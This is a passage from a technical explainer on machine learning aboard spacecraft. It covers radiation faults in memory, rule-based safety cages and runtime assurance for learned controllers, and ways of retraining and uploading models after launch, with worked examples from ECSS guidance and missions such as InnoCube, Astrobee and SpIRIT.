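To find the cells, the engineers wrote patterns into one gigabyte of memory, waited up to 30 seconds and read them back. The first test, on 18 June 2025, found 15 bad addresses, and later ones found 20 and 27 weak bits. Many were in the same places each time, which random upsets would not explain. The engineers then wrote a program that claims the damaged pages of memory so that no other program can use them. In one August run it held 29 pages, and three memory tests afterwards found no errors.

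Two other runs that day failed for other reasons, and the team had to reduce the amount of memory the program reserved. New weak bits also kept appearing. The engineers decided that two results could differ by up to 10 centimetres. This was acceptable because most of the memory holds pixel brightness, and one wrong pixel barely changes the estimated position. The radiation-resistant main computer compares the results, so the damaged processor never checks its own output. If a run fails, the rover tries again.

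On 2 February 2026, after the rover had driven 159 metres, the first attempt failed because an image file did not match its checksum. The next two attempts agreed exactly. The rover adjusted its estimated position by 1.27 metres and reduced the uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5 metres. A second success followed two weeks later.

Two successful runs are a short record, but the failed attempt makes the first one more convincing, since the checks dealt with a real fault on Mars. The method also requires enough time to start over, which the rover has because it is parked and each calculation takes about three minutes. A lander in its last minute of descent would need to run copies of the calculation simultaneously.

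### What identical copies cannot correct

All these protections are designed to make the computer calculate exactly what the network's weights specify. If the network has learned to mistake a half-buried boulder for smooth ground, three undamaged copies will make the same mistake and the voter will pass it on. The checksums will also match, because the arithmetic is correct.

For many onboard models, learned mistakes are a far larger problem than radiation. The cloud detector on Phi-Sat-1 misclassified about 8 percent of its test pictures. If radiation also corrupted one answer in three million, as in the TPU estimate, perfect radiation protection would lower the error rate from 8.00003 percent to 8 percent. To catch the remaining errors, the spacecraft needs a backup that uses a different method and so may be right when the network is wrong.

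## Can simpler software keep a learned model within safe limits?

A backup needs something to decide when to use it. A *safety cage* is conventional software or hardware that blocks or replaces a learned model's output when that output is outside safe limits. The idea predates the use of neural networks in space. ECSS traces it to Elektra, a railway signalling system from around 1991, in which one program worked out the commands and a separate rule-based program checked whether they were suitable.

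Limiting a learned model with simpler software is attractive because engineers don't have to prove anything about the model. They assume it might produce any output, and focus on a few rules that are simple enough to verify with ordinary methods.

### Catastrophic states, invariants and interventions

Engineers start by listing how each part of the system might fail and what that would do to the spacecraft. A model might give no output, a wrong output, or an output at the wrong time, or it might receive bad data. Engineers can list these failures without knowing how the model works inside.

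The cage must prevent the *catastrophic states* that some failures lead to. Suppose a model controls the pressure in a propellant pipe that bursts at 30 bar. A *safety invariant* is a condition that, while it holds, ensures the catastrophic state can still be avoided, such as the pressure staying below 25 bar. A *safety rule* pairs a trigger with a scripted response, such as closing the supply valve when the pressure reaches 22 bar. The gap between 22 and 25 bar gives the valve time to close.

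ECSS divides the responses, or interventions, into two kinds. An *inhibition* prevents a change, for example by blocking the model's command to open the valve further, while an *action* forces one, for example by opening a vent. Blocking a command is usually simpler, but it does not help if the pressure is rising because the pipe is getting warmer.

For each failure on the list, designers should ask which intervention would stop it from spreading, what monitoring that requires, and which option restricts the model least. ECSS also recommends recording the inputs and outputs of both the model and the cage whenever the cage intervenes, preferably including the moments just before. Without these records, operators may learn only that the cage intervened.

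### A lander that has to know its height

ECSS gives the example of a lunar lander that uses a model's estimate of its height above the ground to time its engine firing. If the estimate is too high, the lander fires too late and crashes. If it is too low, the lander fires early and uses extra fuel, which it can survive if it carries enough. But a large enough underestimate can use up all the fuel. ispace's lander ran out 5 kilometres above the Moon because its software put the height at zero.

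In the ECSS design, the model and a conventional algorithm each estimate the height. A *distribution check* scores how unfamiliar the incoming data is compared with the training data, to gauge how far to trust the model. A rule called a *referee* then chooses between the two estimates.

Suppose the model is normally within 1 percent of the true height and the conventional algorithm within 5 percent. At about 2,000 metres, their estimates should differ by at most about 120 metres. If the model gives 2,000 metres and the algorithm gives 1,800, at least one of them has a larger error than normal. If the distribution check also shows that the data are unlike the training data, the referee uses the 1,800 estimate, and the engines fire a little early.

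Near the ground, the referee favours the conventional algorithm because the lander would have hardly any time to recover from a bad answer by the model. Using the conventional algorithm also sacrifices little precision there, since a 5 percent error at 100 metres is only 5 metres.

Both methods might use the same lidar, an instrument that measures distance with laser light. If dust scatters the beam, both may give the same wrong height. ECSS therefore suggests adding one or two more lidars, or a camera. A second lidar helps if the first one breaks, but dust could cause errors in both. A camera works differently, so it has a better chance of being right when the lidar is wrong. Using different methods, sensors or hardware for the same job is called *diversity*, and it is the main defence against common-cause failure. For software in the second-highest criticality category, ECSS also advises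 running the model and the cage on hardware with as little shared power, memory and data wiring as possible.

How much a cage helps depends on how often it fails at the same time as the model:

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{cage misses it} \mid \text{model fails})$$

If the model fails dangerously in one landing in 1,000, and the cage misses one such failure in 100, there is one accident in 100,000 landings. But if a tenth of the model's failures happen in dust that also blinds the cage, the cage misses about 11 percent of failures, and the accident rate rises to about one in 9,000. A team that tested the cage only with random faults would not notice the difference, so it has to test the cage in the conditions that make the model fail.

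### "Do not mitigate ML with more ML"

ECSS recommends building the safety cage around a learned model from conventional parts, and never counting one learned model as protection against the failure of another. A second network may fail on the same images as the first, and it adds new ways to fail that engineers must analyse. Conventional parts are also easier to qualify for flight.

The distribution check makes this advice hard to follow. A table of minimum and maximum values may be enough to check a few sensor readings, but many of the useful detectors of unfamiliar images are themselves learned, and some use features from the same network they monitor.

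A learned detector can still be acceptable if its alarms can only take control away from the model. If it misses something, the spacecraft is no worse off than without a detector, and the conventional limits still apply, while a false alarm only reduces performance somewhat. The detector becomes dangerous when labeling an input "familiar" lets the model override the conventional algorithm. In the lander example, the detector can permit this high above the ground, where there is time to recover, but should not be able to lower down.

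Conventional checks can also be wrong. ECSS describes a cage for a mission in which a model will use pictures to estimate the distance to another spacecraft. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts motion and corrects the prediction with measurements, calculates a range in which the distance should lie. If the model's estimate falls outside that range, the software raises an alarm, and the spacecraft either relies on its other sensors or moves away to avoid a collision.

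The filter that caused ispace's lander to crash made a similar comparison and rejected a correct reading. The rendezvous design is safer mainly because the spacecraft can move away after an alarm, and it then loses only time and fuel, whichever estimate was wrong. The lander did not have that option and continued with the wrong estimate.

### Switching while the backup can still recover

Engineers call a more general version of the cage *runtime assurance*. A fast but untrusted controller flies the spacecraft, a verified backup controller stands by, and a switch selects which one has control. The switch must act while the backup can still recover, so it has to predict what the spacecraft will do.

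Let $x^+$ be the position and velocity that the spacecraft would have after carrying out the untrusted controller's next command. Let $\phi(t, x^+)$ be its state after the backup has then flown it for $t$ seconds. The switch allows the command only if

$$\phi(t, x^+) \in S \ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \qquad \phi(T, x^+) \in B$$

$S$ is the set of safe states, and $B$ is a smaller set in which the backup can keep the spacecraft safe indefinitely. The backup must be able to reach $B$ without leaving $S$.

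For a spacecraft approaching a docking port in a straight line, this comes down to braking distance. If it closes in at speed $v$ and the backup brakes at $a$, it takes $v/a$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, and covers $v^2/2a$. If the switch takes $\tau$ seconds to react, the spacecraft travels another $v\tau$ first. The backup must therefore take over before the distance $d$ falls to

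$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau$$

The stopping distance is the braking distance plus the distance covered during the reaction time. At 0.2 metres per second, with braking of 0.01 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 2 seconds, it is $2 + 0.4 = 2.4$ metres. At twice the speed it is 8.8 metres.

Even this margin is too small if the learned controller is accelerating the spacecraft towards the port when it fails. At 0.01 metres per second squared, the spacecraft covers 0.42 metres during the two-second reaction time and reaches 0.22 metres per second. It then needs another 2.42 metres to stop, or 2.84 in total. The formula also holds only if the thrusters deliver their full braking force. With half that force, a spacecraft that switched at 2.4 metres would hit the port at 0.14 metres per second. The rule also has to permit contact below some low speed, or the spacecraft could never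 dock.

A spacecraft that stops near another may not stay safe, because two spacecraft on slightly different orbits drift relative to each other. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses a backup that steers onto an elliptical path around the target, where the spacecraft can coast without leaving the safe region. The paper's layers of protection are Plan A, the primary controller; Plan B, a filter that often steps in and hands control back; Plan C, the flight to the ellipse; and Plan D, safe mode as a last resort. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) demonstrates a similar switch for a spacecraft that inspects another.

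Some of these filters replace the whole command when it fails the test. Others solve an optimisation problem to find the safe command $u$ that is closest to the learned controller's command $u_L$:

$$\min_u \|u - u_L\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety limits}$$

This interferes less with the learned controller, but the computer has to solve a new problem at every step. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) raises the concern that spacecraft processors may be too slow to do this in real time. In the docking example, each extra second of delay adds at least 20 centimetres to the switching distance. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested networks with such a filter using real drones that imitated the motion of spacecraft.

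A filter enforces only the limits written into it. One that limits approach speed, for example, will not keep the spacecraft's exhaust off the target's solar panels. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, a review of 203 papers. They add that any claim of safety should be about the whole system, including the filter and its assumptions, not just the learned controller.

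### Learned controllers in flight

Lu and colleagues found only two distinct flight demonstrations among those papers, one with Astrobee, a robot on the International Space Station, and one with the satellite InnoCube. Their list does not include the pointing network that Hobbs and colleagues flew, or the Moon tracker, which learned from labelled pictures rather than by reinforcement. All these flights were short, and the spacecraft or robot had a backup.

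| Flight | Learned part | Length | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrobee, May 2025 | Forces and torques that move the robot | About 7 minutes in total | Standard controller holds the robot's position |
| InnoCube, October to December 2025 | Reaction wheel commands | At most 15 minutes per unsupervised run | Controller off, no commands to the wheels |
| Moon tracker, November 2025 to January 2026 | Outline of the Moon in thermal images | Payload usually on for under an hour | Payload off, satellite in safe mode |

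Astrobee is a cube about 30 centimetres wide that uses electric fans to fly through the station's cabin. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer*, report eight manoeuvres on 27 May 2025. The learned controller undocked the robot, turned it both ways and moved it forward. During the first attempt to dock again, the position error passed a set limit, so the software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the ground had lost the signal.

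This is the best flight evidence so far that such a switch works when a learned controller has problems. The team could not establish the cause but suspects the robot's estimate of its position was wrong. If so, the standard controller probably used the same faulty estimate, but it could succeed anyway because holding still requires less accuracy than docking.

The learned controller was also less accurate than a simulation of the standard one, although its undocking met the robot's success criteria. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) describes the same flight and adds that the training made the controller robust to changes in the robot's mass in ground tests.

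InnoCube's team based its cage on the ECSS handbook. Djebko and colleagues were mainly worried that a faulty controller would spin the satellite fast enough to strain its flexible antennas and weaken its radio link and power supply. The cage includes the monitor that trips when the satellite rotates at 20 degrees per second, and it also limits the speed and torque of the wheels.

The cage never had to intervene. This is a good sign for the controller, but it also means that these flights did not test the switch during a real failure. Sixteen manoeuvres, the number that Djebko and colleagues describe in detail, are too few to provide much evidence about rare failures. Even if all sixteen were independent, a controller that triggered the cage in one manoeuvre out of six would have about a 5 percent chance of completing them all without triggering it.

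In one series, the learned controller settled within one degree on all seven turns, while the satellite's usual controller did so on three. The comparison is not quite fair. The mission's strictest requirement was pointing to within 17 degrees, so the usual controller's designers had put no particular emphasis on high performance.

The Moon tracker would have benefited from one more simple rule restricting the Kalman filter's output to the image frame. In the run of 9 January 2026, Lupu and colleagues recorded a pointing error of more than 2,300 pixels after three minutes, although no point in the 640-by-512-pixel image was more than 410 pixels from the centre. The filter had placed the Moon far outside the image, and some of the early runs had no rule to prevent this. The satellite could tolerate such mistakes because its antennas work in almost any orientation, and low battery voltage or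 extreme temperatures can trigger safe mode.

### What makes a cage fail

Simple software can keep a learned model within safe limits only if it can check those limits. It can check speed, pressure and distance, but not whether a cloud mask is correct. A rule could flag a satellite that reports nothing but cloud for a whole day, but it could not tell whether a single picture is cloudy, and the satellite would hardly need the network if it could. Likewise, no simple rule about pictures can confirm that a landing site is free of boulders, although a lidar might measure how rough the ground is.

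The simpler software also needs a trustworthy sensor. In one of InnoCube's tests, the measured speed of a wheel suddenly jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute, while the satellite's orientation was unaffected. The limit for that wheel was 700, so a similar jump from a true speed of 550 would have shut off a healthy controller. A sensor that fails to show real motion is worse. If the gyroscope were stuck at zero, both the controller and the rotation monitor would receive readings of no rotation even while the satellite was turning. The limit on wheel speed would still work, because it depends on a different sensor.

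Limits that are too tight take away the benefit of the model. InnoCube's wheels can reach about 16,400 revolutions per minute, but the cage allowed at most 1,500. Djebko and colleagues had trained the first network without a limit on how fast the satellite could turn, so it might have tripped the cage on a large turn. They then trained it further with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, half the cage's limit. ECSS recommends building the cage's limits into training this way. The penalty only makes violations less likely, so the cage is still needed.

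Switching can itself be dangerous. ECSS warns that the path from an unsafe state to a safe one may pass through other unsafe states, and InnoCube's wheels are a good example. A spinning wheel stores angular momentum. When the wheel stops, the momentum passes to the satellite, which then turns at

$$\omega_{\text{satellite}} = \frac{I_{\text{wheel}}}{I_{\text{satellite}}}\,\omega_{\text{wheel}}$$

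where each $I$ is a moment of inertia, a measure of how hard something is to turn. About InnoCube's long axis, the ratio is $0.0000568 / 0.00985 \approx 0.0058$. If the satellite is still and the wheel is at its limit of 700 revolutions per minute, stopping the wheel leaves the satellite turning about 4 times a minute, or 24 degrees per second. That is faster than the rotation that trips the cage. InnoCube can tolerate some tumbling, but without the limit on wheel speed, a shutdown could have spun it much faster.

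Some tasks have no idle state to fall back on. InnoCube can simply tumble, but a robot arm holding another satellite may need to keep its grip or back away carefully. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that depends less on a switch. The learned model only suggests a starting point, and a conventional optimiser works out the final path using the physics and the limits. A poor suggestion may waste computing time, but the optimiser still checks the path against the limits.

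Final descent is the hardest case. A lander falling at 50 metres per second, with engines that can slow it at 2 metres per second squared, needs $50^2/(2 \times 2) = 625$ metres to stop. If the cage detects an error in the model's height estimate only after the lander has dropped below 625 metres, no backup can prevent a hard impact. If it detects the error earlier, the backup still has to complete the landing, which requires a working sensor, enough fuel and strong evidence that the backup itself is safe. A cage can therefore limit the damage a model does during a landing only if the team has already built a conventional system that can land.

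### Leaving the cage

ECSS acknowledges that a cage restricts the model and adds software to the spacecraft. It considers cages necessary for now, but expects that better verification and explanation methods will let some learned functions, even safety-critical ones, run without them.

Formal verification is most plausible for small controllers. InnoCube's network takes 39 numbers and passes them through three layers of 64 units, and its developers want to add formal verification to the cage. Lu and colleagues caution that proving something about a network does not prove it about the complete spacecraft, with its sensors, wheels and delays. For networks that interpret pictures, the obstacle is still that nobody can write down what they should do.

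Even a learned controller that has been proven safe might benefit from simpler software that keeps it within limits. A proof about the trained weights does not cover a flipped bit, a worn wheel or a broken gyroscope. A monitor that enforces a limit on rotation speed can catch the effects of all three if it has a sensor that still works.

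## Can a model be corrected after launch?

A safety cage limits the harm a model can do, but it does not improve the model's answers. To improve them, engineers have to change the weights, and several teams have done this for models in orbit. Showing that the new version is better is harder, because the low-bandwidth radio link that slows the update also limits how much data engineers receive to evaluate it.

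### The usual loop

On Earth, developers correct a model by collecting new examples, labelling them, retraining it and releasing the new weights. For a satellite, new pictures have to come down by radio, and the new weights have to go up over the *uplink*, the radio link that carries data to the spacecraft.

This would have been very slow for SpIRIT, the nanosatellite with a cloud detector of 2.5 million weights. Joukhadar and colleagues had about 1 megabyte a day of downlink and 100 kilobytes a day of uplink, which they shared with other instruments. A full-resolution picture takes 6 to 7 megabytes, so ten pictures would need about two months to come down. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per weight, the new weights would take even longer to go up:

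$$\frac{2{,}500{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes}}{100{,}000 \text{ bytes per day}} = 100 \text{ days}$$

One round of correction would take more than five months, even if nothing else used the links. Ten yes-or-no labels fit in two bytes, plus a little more data to identify the pictures.

Many satellites have faster links. *SateLight* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical uplink at tens to a few hundred kilobits per second, with four to six contacts a day of about ten minutes each. At 100 kilobits per second, SpIRIT's weights would take about 13 minutes to upload, or two contacts. How hard it is to update a model therefore depends on how much of the link the mission can spare.

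*In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) describes the full process of correcting a model after launch, carried out on Dauntless David, a satellite carrier launched in June 2021. The model mapped floods and had been trained on Sentinel-2 images with pixels 10 metres wide. It produced mostly random noise on images from the carrier's own webcam-like camera, whose pixels were about a kilometre wide. The team tried matching the colours of the two cameras and shrinking the training images to the coarser resolution, but neither helped enough.

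The team then downloaded four pictures, outlined the water, land and cloud by hand, and cut the pictures into 5,048 overlapping tiles for training. It tested the retraining by training on three pictures and checking the model on the fourth, repeating this until each picture had served as the test. The retrained networks did about as well as the originals had done on Sentinel-2 pictures, or better. Uploads had to stay under 500 kilobytes, so the team sent up a simple network with about 260,000 weights instead of the alternatives, which were 16 to 28 times larger. In orbit, the new network drew a good water map, except that it marked some water that wasn't there in a corner that the lens had darkened.

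This is the most convincing correction of an onboard model so far. The original model did so badly with the new camera that four pictures were enough to show an improvement, but they are weak evidence of how the corrected model would do in other places and seasons.

### Sending fewer bytes

Using a small network is the simplest way to reduce the amount of data sent to the spacecraft. The file for InnoCube's learned controller is 105 kilobytes, according to Djebko and colleagues, so even SpIRIT could have received it in about a day.

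For larger networks, engineers can send only the parts of the weights that have changed. Bonham-Carter and colleagues designed Mission Persistence to receive patch files of this kind. Patching makes the upload much smaller if the developers retrain one layer, but ordinary retraining changes nearly every weight a little, so the patch may be almost as large as the network.

Developers can make an update smaller by restricting how the weights change. Suppose a layer has a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. Developers can train two thin tables, one of 1,000 by 4 numbers and one of 4 by 1,000, whose product is the change to the full table. The satellite then needs only 8,000 numbers instead of a million. This is called a *low-rank update*. *Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data* (2026) proposes a version for satellites whose cameras record many wavelengths.

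When the whole network has to change, operators can send the most important weights first. In *Quantority*, Kondrateva, Dietzel and Scheuermann simulated this for a network of 15 million weights, about 60 megabytes, and a small satellite with one ground station. A full upload took 53 hours. At the link's nominal 500 kilobits per second, it would have taken 16 minutes of contact, so nominal speed can be a poor guide to upload time. Pauses between contacts doubled the time, and much of the rest presumably came from sending small packets that the satellite had to acknowledge.

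Their method sends a rough copy of the network first:

1. The ground selects the 30 percent of weights that are furthest from zero, since these usually affect the answers most. One bit per weight marks the selection, which takes 1.9 megabytes.
2. It divides the selected weights into groups of four and replaces each group with the closest of 128 standard patterns. The number of a pattern takes 7 bits, while four exact weights take 128. This adds about 1 megabyte.
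3. The satellite fills in the patterns and sets all other weights to zero. Exact weights replace these values as they arrive.

The simulated satellite's network classified small everyday photographs with 86 percent accuracy by the end of the first contact and about 93 percent later in the upload. The method has not had a comparable trial in orbit, but it would suit missions where a rough correction today is more useful than an exact one in two days.

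### Training on the satellite

If the satellite trains the model itself, the new weights do not have to be sent from the ground. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Inference and Training On-Board of Satellites*, showed that this can take very little computing. A frozen network on the carrier ION SCV004 reduced each small picture tile to 128 numbers, and a classifier with only 129 weights learned to recognise cloud from them. One pass through the 1,305 training tiles took about a tenth of a second.

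The classifier found 95 percent of the cloudy tiles, and 97 percent of the tiles it marked as cloudy were cloudy. But the tiles came from Sentinel-2 and their labels were prepared on Earth, so the experiment demonstrated fast training rather than adaptation to a new camera.

The Moon tracker, by contrast, learned from pictures taken by the satellite's own camera. Lupu and colleagues report that the labels came to 172 kilobytes, because each had to outline the Moon, while the network's weights would have taken 6.5 megabytes. The network's overlap with the correct outlines rose above 0.9 out of 1. The team set aside only a quarter of the 40 pictures for checking and testing, so this test was also small, but the later tracking flights support its result.

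| Route | Data used for the correction | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on Earth, send weights | Four pictures down, a small network up | Each flight picture tested in turn | Usable flood maps instead of noise |
| Send weights in stages | 2.9 of about 60 megabytes at first | Simulation with everyday photographs | 86 percent accuracy after one contact |
| Train a small classifier in orbit | 1,305 labelled tiles from another satellite | Other tiles from the same source | 95 percent of cloudy tiles found |
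| Train the Moon tracker in orbit | 172 kilobytes of labels up | A few flight pictures, then tracking | Overlap above 0.9 |
| Update SpIRIT's last layer in orbit | Ten yes-or-no labels up | 20 flight pictures | 19 correct answers instead of 2 |

### SpIRIT's update

SpIRIT's update needed by far the least data and seems to have worked very well. The team first ran the original model on 128 pictures taken in orbit, which took seven runs over several weeks at 20 pictures a run. The satellite sent down the time, place and model score for each picture but kept the picture itself.

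The team labelled pictures it had not seen by using ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather, to find the cloud cover at 36 points around the centre of each picture. If the average was above 20 percent, the team labelled the picture "cloudy". If cloud cover varied too much between points, the satellite sent a 500-kilobyte thumbnail and a person labelled the picture. This produced 101 labels from weather data and 27 from people, with 95 cloudy pictures and 33 clear ones.

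The original model did very badly. Its *AUC*, the chance that a random cloudy picture gets a higher cloud score than a random clear one, was 0.555, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The team raised accuracy from 42 to 57 percent by rescaling the scores and moving the threshold for "cloudy", but always answering "cloudy" would have given 74 percent. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC stayed at 0.555, and improving it required changing the weights.

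For training, the team chose the ten pictures on which the rescaled score $p$ and the average cloud cover $w$, as a fraction, differed most:

$$\delta = |p - w|$$

All ten pictures were clear, which is unsurprising given the formula. Most of the rescaled scores were near 0.7. With that score, a fully cloudy picture gives $\delta = 0.3$ and a perfectly clear one gives 0.7, so clear pictures come first even though the model was also missing many clouds. Choosing by disagreement also tends to select pictures with wrong labels. Taking the five largest disagreements from each class would have required no extra uplink.

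The satellite then trained only the last layer, going through the ten pictures five times. The team planned to test the new model on the other 118 pictures but recovered one run of 20 before the satellite failed. The failure also ruled out a second round of training.

### What 20 pictures can show

On those 20 pictures, the original model had given 2 correct answers, and the updated one gave 19. Joukhadar and colleagues sensibly compared both versions on the same pictures, so easier scenes cannot explain the difference. They summarise the change with the *F1 score*, which combines correct "cloudy" answers ($TP$), clear pictures marked as cloudy ($FP$) and missed clouds ($FN$):

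$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The original model found 1 of the 17 cloudy pictures and wrongly marked 2 clear ones as cloudy, for a score of $2/20 = 0.100$. The updated model found all 17 and wrongly marked 1 clear one as cloudy, for a score of $34/35 = 0.971$.

But 17 of the 20 pictures were cloudy, so a program that always answered "cloudy" would score $34/37 = 0.919$ without looking at them. The updated model did better than that program by recognising two of the three clear pictures. Two "clear" answers placed at random would both be right only 1.6 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the model could tell clear pictures from cloudy ones, but it rests on two pictures.

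The AUC is also inconclusive. It rose from 0.284 to 0.794 on these pictures, but the original model had scored 0.555 on the full set, so the starting point was unusually low. When the team redrew the sample 5,000 times to see how much the result depended on particular pictures, the updated model's AUC fell between 0.412 and 1.000 in 95 percent of the draws. That range includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. In addition, 16 of the 20 labels came from weather data, and nobody had checked them against the pictures.

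The direction of the change is puzzling too. In the simplest kind of training, each picture changes the constant $b$ in the last layer by

$$\Delta b = -\eta\,(p - y)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, $p$ is the model's cloud probability, and $y$ is 1 for a cloudy picture and 0 for a clear one. With only clear pictures, $y$ is always 0, so $b$ can only fall. The weights on features that are active in those pictures fall as well. The team's algorithm adjusts the size of the steps but pushes the same way. Training should therefore have made "cloudy" answers rarer in general, but they rose from 3 to 18 out of 20.

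Joukhadar and colleagues do not explain the shift. Reversed labels could have caused it, and so could a difference in how the software prepared the pictures. Without knowing the cause, nobody could predict what ten more labels would have done. The flight shows that a satellite can carry out an update with almost no uplink, but not that the update improved the cloud detector.

The team might have learned more by training the last layer on Earth. If the satellite computes a thousand features for each picture, the features for all 128 pictures take up about half a megabyte, which is about half of what SpIRIT can send down in a day. The team could then have tried many updates, tested them on pictures it had not used for training, and sent up a last layer of a few kilobytes.

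### Bennu and Voyager 1

Spacecraft teams were making late corrections long before they flew trained networks. NASA's OSIRIS-REx had to touch the asteroid Bennu to collect a sample. *Lessons Learned from OSIRIS-Rex Autonomous Navigation Using Natural Feature Tracking* describes the original plan, in which the spacecraft would guide itself to the surface by lidar. According to NASA, the team expected a safe site 50 metres across, but the largest on Bennu was 16 metres, and lidar guidance was not precise enough for it.

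The team switched to Natural Feature Tracking, which works out the spacecraft's position and speed by comparing camera pictures with a stored catalogue of terrain features. *Autonomous navigation performance using natural feature tracking* reports that the system guided the sample collection in October 2020, after rehearsals at the asteroid.

GPS World's *Optical navigation enables sample collection from asteroid* notes that the mission added feature tracking at its critical design review, before launch. The team had a second method ready, time to build the catalogue, and a chance to test the method over the real terrain before relying on it.

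Voyager 1 had no alternative system to switch to. On 14 November 2023, its data became unreadable, although the probe still received commands. NASA (2024) traced the fault to a failed chip that held part of the software for packaging data. SpacePolicyOnline's *Voyager 1 Back in Action Thanks to JPL Engineers* reports that a signal took 22.5 hours to reach the probe. Engineers therefore waited almost two days for the reply to each command.

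Voyager 1's engineers moved the lost code to working memory. SpaceDaily's *Voyager 1 reestablishes communication after silence for five months* explains that they had to split it into sections, store these in different places and make them work together. They started with the code for data about the probe's condition, which would let them see whether the repair worked, and left the science data for later. Readable status data returned in April 2024, and all the science instruments were eventually sending data again, according to Universe Magazine's *Interstellar repairs complete*.

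Voyager's engineers knew what the missing code was supposed to do. Engineers can similarly repair a network with damaged weights by loading the original file into working memory. A learned mistake is harder to correct because no earlier version was right, and the new weights need fresh evidence.

### How an update can do harm

Training can remove one error and introduce another. Suppose a cloud detector multiplies a picture's brightness by 2, subtracts 1, and reports cloud if the result is positive. A snowfield with a brightness of 0.9 gives 0.8, so the detector calls it cloudy. Training on snowfields might lower the multiplier to 1. The snowfield then gives $-0.1$ and is correctly labeled clear, but every cloud with the same brightness is now labeled clear too. A real network has other features that could separate snow from cloud, but it needs examples of both to learn to use them.

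Losing old abilities while learning new ones is called *catastrophic forgetting*. *PAseos Simulates the Environment for Operating multiple Spacecraft* (2023) observed it in two simulated satellites that trained on their own data and sometimes exchanged models. Accuracy rose after each exchange and fell when a satellite resumed training on its own data. Both satellites reached over 91 percent accuracy with exchanges, but less than 70 percent when they trained alone. *MLFCIL* (2026) reports that merging models from satellites with different data can make forgetting worse. Its remedy includes replaying stored features of old examples during training, which take up far less space than the pictures.

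A team needs test pictures of both the old and new conditions to notice forgetting. SpIRIT's test included three clear pictures. Even if the model had got all three right, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate for clear pictures would have been 63 percent.

Geng and colleagues warn that if the model also decides which pictures reach Earth, the evidence of its mistakes may never arrive. Operators can reduce the problem by having the satellite send a random sample of the pictures the model rejects. To show that fewer than 5 percent of rejections are wrong, they would need about 60 thumbnails with no wrong rejections among them. At SpIRIT's rate of two thumbnails a day, that takes a month, and the count starts again after every update.

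Mission Persistence should provide better evidence. It launched in 2025, according to Mission Control's *Canada's Giant Leap for AI in Space*. The team plans to retrain some models on new pictures for a year and compare them with others whose weights stay frozen. Before sending up a new model, the team requires 70 percent accuracy and a successful run on hardware like the satellite's. These requirements are reasonable for sorting pictures of land cover.

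An update can also fail before the new model is ever used. When Lupu and colleagues tried training on a ground copy of their computer, the copy lost power after about 30 seconds. Their earlier stress test had drawn more power on average, but training caused short spikes that the supply could not handle. They fixed this by lowering the computer's power limit from 20 to 15 watts. Overheating can also stop a long computation partway, as Li, Zhang and colleagues found when they ran an image-and-text model in orbit (*AI Infrastructure in Space*, 2026).

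A partly loaded network can be useless even if the satellite handles the file correctly. In some of Kondrateva and colleagues' simulations, an older transmission method left the network at 10 percent accuracy after the first contact, the same as guessing at random among ten classes. Wen and colleagues warn that a failed software update can, in extreme cases, permanently disable a satellite.

### Loading in stages and going back

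Most of these failures are manageable if the old model keeps running until the new one is complete and tested. The satellite can store the new weights separately and use a checksum to check them for damage. *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) also recommends that every update carry a version number and a digital signature, so that the satellite can reject weights from an attacker. In Kondrateva and colleagues' design, each transmission includes one bit that sets whether the satellite uses the new weights at once or holds them. Engineers on Earth can work out when enough weights will have arrived to make the switch worthwhile.

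The satellite can then run the new network on stored pictures with known answers, including examples of everything the old network did well. If the new network passes, both can process new pictures for a while, with the satellite acting only on the old one's answers. This needs more computing, and the team still needs a source of labels, but it exposes many bad updates before they do harm. The team can decide before launch which changes it will allow and which tests they must pass, much as makers of some medical devices get their update plans approved in advance.

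If the new version still fails, the satellite needs a *rollback*, a return to an earlier working version. On InnoCube, operators can switch to another stored network. Wen and colleagues' SateLight system sends only the differences between two versions of a program and rebuilds the new version aboard. If the update fails, it returns to the last stable version. SateLight rebuilt all ten test programs correctly in a simulated satellite environment, though a correctly rebuilt file can still contain a badly trained model. The team also tried the system on a satellite in orbit.

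The final fallback should be a version that no update can overwrite. On Lupu and colleagues' satellite, the flight computer starts from a read-only copy of its basic software after every power reset. Updates go into a second copy, and if that fails, the computer returns to the original at the next start. The computer that runs the networks can return to a separate snapshot of its files from launch. A small controller can trigger this, so recovery does not depend on the computer that has failed.

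Automatic rollback works best for crashes, which software can easily detect. A badly trained network keeps running and would never trigger a rollback, so operators also need an alarm for suspicious answers, such as a sudden doubling in the share of pictures it labels cloudy. Rollback restores only the software, so it cannot recover pictures that a bad update deleted or fuel that the update wasted.

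## What evidence do NASA and ESA ask for?

Before a model or an update flies, its developers have to convince the people responsible for the mission that it is safe enough. NASA and ESA have detailed rules about the evidence they need for ordinary flight software. For learned models, they have so far published mostly guidance, which describes the kinds of evidence a team should collect but rarely specifies how much is enough.

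### Why the usual evidence does not cover the weights

With ordinary software, engineers break a requirement such as "start the engine at 600 metres" into smaller pieces until each corresponds to a few lines of code and a test. A reviewer can follow these links in both directions to find unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for.

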